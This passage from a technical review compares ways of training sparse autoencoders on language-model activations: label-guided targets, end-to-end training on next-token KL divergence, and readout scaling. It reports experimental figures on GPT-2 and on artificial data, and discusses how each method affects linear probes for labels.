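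The small size of the effect may explain this. In Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, the average AUC gap between probes on x and on 128 latents was 0.015. If an SAE closed a tenth of that gap, the AUC would rise by 0.0015, which few experiments could detect.

The extra term also does not protect the network's own later layers, which cannot refit their weights. This is why the new SAEs could lower GPT-2's accuracy at choosing between two names more than ordinary SAEs did.

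A user who knows roughly which labels will matter can replace some of the random targets with ones chosen to suit those labels. Deshpande tried this on artificial activations in which some features were fainter than others, giving extra weight to targets built from the faint ones. On new combinations of those features, the median distortion was 25.3% lower than for an ordinary SAE. Distortion fell in all ten runs, and squared error did not increase. Part of this gain did not depend on choosing the right targets. The targeted SAE had only 14.1% less distortion than a control trained with the same targets shuffled among the examples.

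The test combinations came from the same family as the training targets, so the result does not show whether the method works for labels outside that family. Deshpande leaves real families of labels to future work. The method currently addresses only the loss of evidence that a linear probe can read from x but not from x̂. It does not help with a label such as ab, which a linear probe cannot read even from x.

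### Training on the network's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, let the network itself determine what is worth keeping. They first run the network normally and record y, its probabilities for the next token. They then replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers, and get a second set of probabilities, ŷ. The network's weights stay fixed, and the SAE trains to minimise

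KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. The loss does not require x̂ to resemble x, so the network can reach the same predictions through different computations. The activations in later layers did differ more from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. A second version adds the squared error at every later layer to the loss, to keep those activations close to the originals.

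Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that did similar damage to the model's predictions.

| Training | Increase in language-model loss | L0 | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

An SAE trained end to end needs at most about half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE. Training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long, but a wider dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably improve the ordinary SAE. Deshpande notes that Adam Karvonen later got much of the benefit with less compute by briefly fine-tuning on both KL and squared error.

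Whether end-to-end training helps a classifier depends on how much the network uses the label to predict text. Suppose the later layers use b and ignore a in the (10a, b) example. If the SAE has room for only one of them, end-to-end training keeps b, while ordinary training keeps a. Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE faithfully represented one direction that had little effect on the output, but an SAE trained on the output and later layers did not. A label that depended on that direction would be harder to detect after end-to-end training.

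The loss also does not require the evidence to take any particular form. The later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information in x̂ that a linear probe cannot read, and that information need not be concentrated in a few latents. Braun and colleagues judged their SAEs mainly by next-token loss, the number of latents and interpretability, none of which measures whether probes for labels improved.

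### How output scaling decides which errors count

Measuring error at the output does not treat all directions equally either. A language model turns its final activation into a score for each token by multiplying it by a matrix, called the readout. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied what happens because the readout stretches some directions more than others. If σⱼ is the stretch along direction j and eⱼ is the error in that direction, then

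squared error in the scores = Σⱼ σⱼ² eⱼ²

When a readout stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the other. Suppose a readout multiplies the second entry of (10a, b) by 100 and leaves the first unchanged. The scores are then (10a, 100b), and b accounts for 99% of their variance. An SAE with two latents, trained on these scores under the same rules as before, keeps b and loses a.

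Xiao and Wilson compared SAEs trained on the scores with SAEs trained after undoing the stretch. For a fixed model and set of outputs, each version can be converted into the other, so both contain the same information and differ only in how they weight errors. They built artificial data from known features and measured the average cosine similarity between the learned directions and the true ones. When the features were sparse before the readout stretched them, undoing a stretch ratio of 100 raised the similarity from 0.506 to 0.913.

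The result reversed when they generated the features directly in the space of the scores. The similarity was then 0.836 for SAEs trained on the scores and 0.482 for SAEs trained after undoing the stretch. The stretch ratio was 100 in both cases, so it alone does not determine which version is better. That depends on the space in which the features are sparse, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

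With three language models, each kind of SAE usually did best on the measure closest to its training. Undoing the stretch gave better reconstruction on the unstretched measure in all 18 settings, but SAEs trained on the scores reproduced the scores better in 17. In a smaller experiment with a few output labels, longer training shrank the gap from 0.0198 to 0.0016, so some of the difference between such SAEs may come from stopping training early.

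For these three models, undoing the stretch gives a rotated copy of the final activation. An ordinary SAE on that activation therefore already weights errors this way, and only someone who trains on outputs has to choose a weighting. End-to-end training probably keeps some of the readout's weighting, since it also measures error after the readout. Changing the weighting affects which evidence the code loses when it cannot keep everything, but does not by itself make the evidence linearly readable or concentrate it. Xiao and Wilson treat usefulness for detecting labels as a separate question from reconstruction.

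### Changing only the architecture

Most new SAE designs change the encoder or the sparsity penalty and use no information about any task. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE architectures and found no statistically significant improvement in probing. They could have missed a small gain, because differences between SAEs are hard to measure.

Yin and colleagues' trainable encoder function, which improved reconstruction without harming probes, fits the same pattern. It adds only 20 numbers to an existing SAE and trains in at most about 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, but its loss does not direct the improvement towards the evidence for a label.

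Two other changes that use no labels have helped more: Smith and colleagues' further training on chat data, and FISTA with a learned dictionary.
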